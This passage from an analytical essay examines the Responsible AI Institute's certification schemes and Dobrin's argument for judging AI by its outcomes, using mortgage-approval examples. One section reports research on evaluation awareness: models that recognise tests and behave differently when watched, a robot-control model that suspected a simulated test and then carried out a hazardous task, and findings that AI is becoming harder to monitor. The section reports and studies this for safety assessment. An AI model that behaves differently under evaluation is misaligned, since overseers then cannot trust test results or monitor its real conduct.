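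The advice was in demand. Lefaivre Škopac said that the institute had run dozens of assessment workshops, which brought together legal, technical and marketing staff who seldom talked to each other about AI. Most members used the assessment this way, and some membership packages included it. These workshops may well have done more good than a certificate would have, but the institute was consulting rather than certifying.

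### What SCC did next

After the pilot, SCC concentrated on certifying organisations. According to the 2024 report, it next planned to build a full accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 and train assessors. It announced no such programme for the institute's scheme.

Sartoretto reported the first result in a 2025 SCC article, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. MHM Advisory had become the first firm that SCC accredited to certify organisations against the ISO standard. A principal at the firm warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, since nobody checks whether those firms are competent or impartial.

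SCC also concluded from the pilot that the ISO standard is deliberately general, and recommended adding schemes for particular sectors or applications for higher-risk uses, with criteria that auditors can test. The institute had set out to fill this gap in 2022, so its basic idea held up better than its scheme. SCC did not recommend the institute's scheme in particular.

### Badges and an assurance lab

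The institute no longer appears to offer the 2022 scheme. The Responsible AI Institute's *Frequently asked questions*, from 2025, lists newer assessments and badges but not the scheme or its levels from Certified to Platinum. There is no known announcement of its withdrawal, and no known full certificate issued under it. By the time SCC published its report, the institute's three main contributors had all left their posts.

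Its replacement came after Dobrin's presidency, so on the available evidence he deserves neither credit nor blame for it. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAISE Pathways* describes a members-only programme with more than 1,100 controls drawn from 17 standards. Members evaluate themselves on the institute's platform and can earn badges for governance, security, sustainability and even cost efficiency, which has little to do with whether an AI system treats people fairly.

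A member earns a badge after putting 70% of the controls in place. This threshold isn't directly comparable to the old 50% minimum, which applied to a score for the quality of answers rather than the share of controls implemented. The institute does not explain whether some controls are compulsory, and if none are, a company could miss the most important ones and still get its badge. The new programme has a public registry, which the 2022 guidebook lacked, so buyers can check whether a badge is real.

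In 2026 the institute added TrustX, a programme for classifying an AI system's risks, choosing suitable controls and checking that they work. On 15 June the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced TrustX for Finance, a version for banks aimed at AI systems that act on their own. In October the institute unveiled the TrustX Assurance Lab at an event advertised to members in its *RAISE 2026*.

The lab tests whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, stay within set limits. If it does this well, it will fix one of the worst weaknesses of the 2022 scheme, which let auditors score a company's documents without running its system. An outside auditor would still be useful, because the institute calls the lab independent but launched it and depends on dues from companies that may want to pass.

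## Dobrin's public case for judging AI by its outcomes

On 5 April 2023, Dobrin explained on the American television news programme PBS NewsHour how he thought people should assess AI. Days earlier, more than 1,000 technology leaders and academics had called for a pause in advanced AI development in an open letter. In the transcript by Bennett, Norris and Hastings, the presenter, Geoff Bennett, reads out the letter's warning about an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories and asks Dobrin what is causing such alarm.

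Dobrin began by explaining that the model behind ChatGPT learns from a vast amount of internet text to predict what comes next, which he called "auto-complete, but on a lot of steroids". It therefore picks up both good and bad online behavior. The discussion site Reddit, for example, is a great place for a machine to learn how people converse, but it also contains a lot of hate, misogyny and racism.

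Dobrin then turned to ChatGPT's public release. For years before that, only approved users had access to the same technology, and developers could fix the problems those users found. He said an early version would give out his Social Security number if asked, though he offered no evidence. He compared the release to handing out uranium without teaching anyone to build a reactor.

Dobrin proposed regulating anything that affects a person's health, wealth or livelihood, and judging AI systems by their results. He said the EU was already regulating outcomes. However, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and its rules for high-risk systems also covered documentation, data and human oversight.

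Dobrin gave the example of mortgage applicants, who he said "don't care if the model is biased" but do care whether the outcome is. They need to know why they got the decision they did, but don't necessarily need an explanation of the model. The AI and a person usually make that decision together, so studying either one alone can mislead.

Dobrin said the letter also called for tools to assess AI, and he presented the institute's tools as an answer. He did not say whether he supported a pause. His answer only partly addressed the letter's complaint that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Measuring outcomes may help with prediction and control, but Dobrin proposed judging AI without understanding it.

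### What approval rates show

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a mortgage. The bank approves 600 people in group A and 420 in group B. Anyone with the records can calculate the approval rates, 60% and 42%, without seeing the bank's model. With this many applicants, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so the 18-point gap needs an explanation.

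Approval rates also reflect the staff's decisions. The model might have recommended 600 approvals in each group, and the bank's underwriters might then have overruled it for 180 people in group B. An assessor who studied only the model would find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, and Dobrin was right to stress it.

But the same totals could have a different cause:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
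|---|---|---|
| Higher-income applicants | 560 of 800 (70%) | 308 of 440 (70%) |
| Lower-income applicants | 40 of 200 (20%) | 112 of 560 (20%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

In this version the bank treats people with similar incomes alike, and the whole gap arises because fewer people in group B have high incomes. That may still be unfair if the bank gives income more weight than it deserves. Repayment records would help settle this, but they cover only the people who got a loan, so the bank never finds out whether those it refused would have paid it back.

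The remedy depends on the cause. If the underwriters are biased, the bank should retrain or replace them rather than change the model. Retraining them won't help if the model relies too much on income.

Approval rates are also useless to a refused applicant who wants to know why. The bank can often find out without understanding the model's inner workings. If the model approves the same application with $10,000 less debt, debt was part of the reason. This test supports Dobrin's distinction between explaining a model and explaining a decision, but it requires someone to run the model, and it doesn't explain what the underwriter was thinking.

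Another limit is that outcome data describe the past. If the bank has lent only to people with salaries, its records are little help in predicting how the model will treat the self-employed. By the time there are enough cases to tell, some people may have lost a house they could have afforded. Outcomes are also hard to judge in small groups. If the bank approves 18 of 30 people in one group and 13 of 30 in the other, the gap is about as large as before, but it could easily be due to chance.

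Dobrin gave a numerical version of his test in a 2023 interview with Oprea. He said a bank could require that women make up between 45% and 55% of the people getting a mortgage, and men the rest. It would not use a model that fell outside those limits. Taken literally, this rule concerns each group's share of the loans, not its approval rate, and it can give the wrong answer in both directions:

| Applicants | Women approved | Men approved | Women's share of loans | Result |
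|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 women, 700 men | 180 (60%) | 420 (60%) | 30% | Model blocked |
| 1,000 women, 500 men | 400 (40%) | 400 (80%) | 50% | Model allowed |

The first bank fails because fewer women applied, even though it approves women and men at the same rate. The second passes even though it approves men twice as often as women. A limit on the gap between approval rates would avoid both mistakes. Dobrin may have been simplifying for a business magazine. He also said in the interview that people should try to remove only the biases that matter to the decision at hand, not every bias in AI.

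### How the argument fits the institute's scheme

On PBS, Dobrin said the institute measured outcomes. But its 2022 scheme mostly scored practices such as documentation, data quality and governance, so a bank that approved 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from the other could still have earned a certificate.

Dobrin had described the work differently elsewhere. An undated profile in Analytics Insight, written soon after he left IBM, reports his view that responsible AI requires companies to measure six dimensions of a system, including explainability. The Responsible AI Institute's *The EU AI Act Explained* puts the number at seven and argues that regulation should reflect all of them. He probably left most of this out on television because he had only a few minutes.

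Dobrin could reply that good data, clear responsibilities and careful documentation help produce better outcomes. This reply has considerable merit. A bank's new model has no record of real decisions, so an assessor has to look at how the bank built and tested it. If approval rates are later unequal, good documentation also makes it easier to find out why.

Dobrin's advice to companies was mostly about process. On 9 May 2023 he told LRN that every company should name the person who would be "wearing that orange jumpsuit" if its AI caused serious trouble. He also wanted companies to have an ethics board that the chief executive would never overrule. He said IBM's ethics board had stopped projects and kept the company from offering clients some large contracts.

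But if these practices are a means to better outcomes, a certification scheme should check whether they work. The institute could have kept its governance questions and also required banks to report each group's approval rate and keep the gap between groups within a limit. The reply also fails for explanations, which are not only a means to better outcomes. A bank owes a refused applicant a reason even if it approves every group at the same rate.

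### When a model can recognise a test

An assessor who tests an AI system before release has to assume that it will behave the same way with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" behind safety benchmarks. The assumption is safe for a conventional lending model, because inputs such as income and debt don't reveal whether they come from a customer or an auditor. It is much less safe for language models. Dobrin was discussing language models on PBS, and he said the institute's methods also applied to them.

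The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. It published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. That figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or changed its behaviour.

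If a model does behave better when it suspects a test, the test results can be badly wrong. Suppose it gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of the assessor's conversations but in only 10% of real ones. The assessor will see harmful advice in about 1.2% of conversations, while real users will get it in 4.6%. Running more tests won't correct the error, because it will only make the 1.2% estimate more precise.

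Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it detects that nothing it does in the test will have real consequences. They showed 12 models records of both tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It is less clear how much this ability affects what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was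 in a simulated test and that a refusal might be the correct answer, then went ahead with the hazardous task.

Developers could do more to settle the question. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Some evaluators already treat this awareness as a serious problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was in a test.

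Dobrin could answer that assessors should measure outcomes in real use, where an AI has no test to detect. That would help, but some harm would occur before anyone measured it, and some would be hard to spot. A refused mortgage leaves a record, but when an AI agent carries out a long task on its own, a company often relies on a second AI to check its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

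This is awkward for Dobrin's critics too, because it means that models are also getting harder to understand. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise, because accountability depends on that scrutiny. Dobrin's advice to concentrate on outcomes is mostly sound for mortgages, but assessors of AI agents need every kind of evidence they can get.

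The AISI tests also make Dobrin's description of language models look dated. In May 2023 he told LRN that they regurgitate information that is already out there. 凤凰网 reported that by late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Dobrin also told LRN that general AI was probably another 50 years away, but he equated it with sentient AI, and sentience is a separate question from capability.

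### Regulation and the business case

From the start of his presidency, Dobrin wanted governments to regulate AI, and he became more specific about how over time. In December 2022 he told AI Business that "regulation is going to be required". He said AI could speed up the bad decisions people had made in the past or help make the world better.

In April 2023 Bennett suggested on PBS that the industry would have to police itself because governments could not keep up. Dobrin compared the situation to social media, and expected Congress to get about as much out of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as it had out of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. He said members of Congress needed to educate themselves, and citizens who wanted regulation should make it "a ballot box issue".

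A month later, on LRN's podcast, he rejected self-regulation, saying that the internet and social media companies had tried it and "failed miserably". He wanted a public body for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because AI had become as much a part of society as food and medicine. The EU had given companies two years to comply with its data protection law, which he thought would be too long for AI. He suggested that the institute's assessments could help in the meantime. The institute stood to gain from this, but his concern about delay may still be valid.

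The comparison with the FDA suits his case for judging AI by its outcomes, because the agency can approve a drug that nobody fully understands if trials show that it is safe and effective. But the FDA also inspects factories, so it does not rely on trial outcomes alone. Tests of AI may also be less reliable than drug trials, because an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

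On 2 December 2022, Dobrin told RTInsights that hardly anyone wants to create irresponsible AI. But some organisations, he said, struggled to make a business case for responsible AI, so it lost out to other priorities, especially in difficult times. This explanation is plausible, and it helps show why he thought goodwill was not enough.

By May 2023 Dobrin was arguing that clear AI rules are good for business. He told LRN that they speed up innovation because employees know what the company allows and don't waste time on projects it will later stop. He said a report from the consultancy PwC had found that organisations with good AI rules innovate more and put AI into use faster. Even if that is true, the rules may not be the reason, since a well-run company is likely to be good at both making rules and innovating.

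His preference for outcomes may have come from business. He told Oprea that managers at Monsanto only cared whether AI would help them hit their targets, so his team began reporting the money it made or saved and the effect on customer satisfaction. On LRN's podcast he dismissed the number of models a company has built as a "vanity metric". He wanted every project to begin with the questions of who would use the system and who would be affected by it. In lending, for example, the underwriter uses the model but the decision affects the applicant, and a bank that measures only its own profits could easily miss the harm to the applicant.
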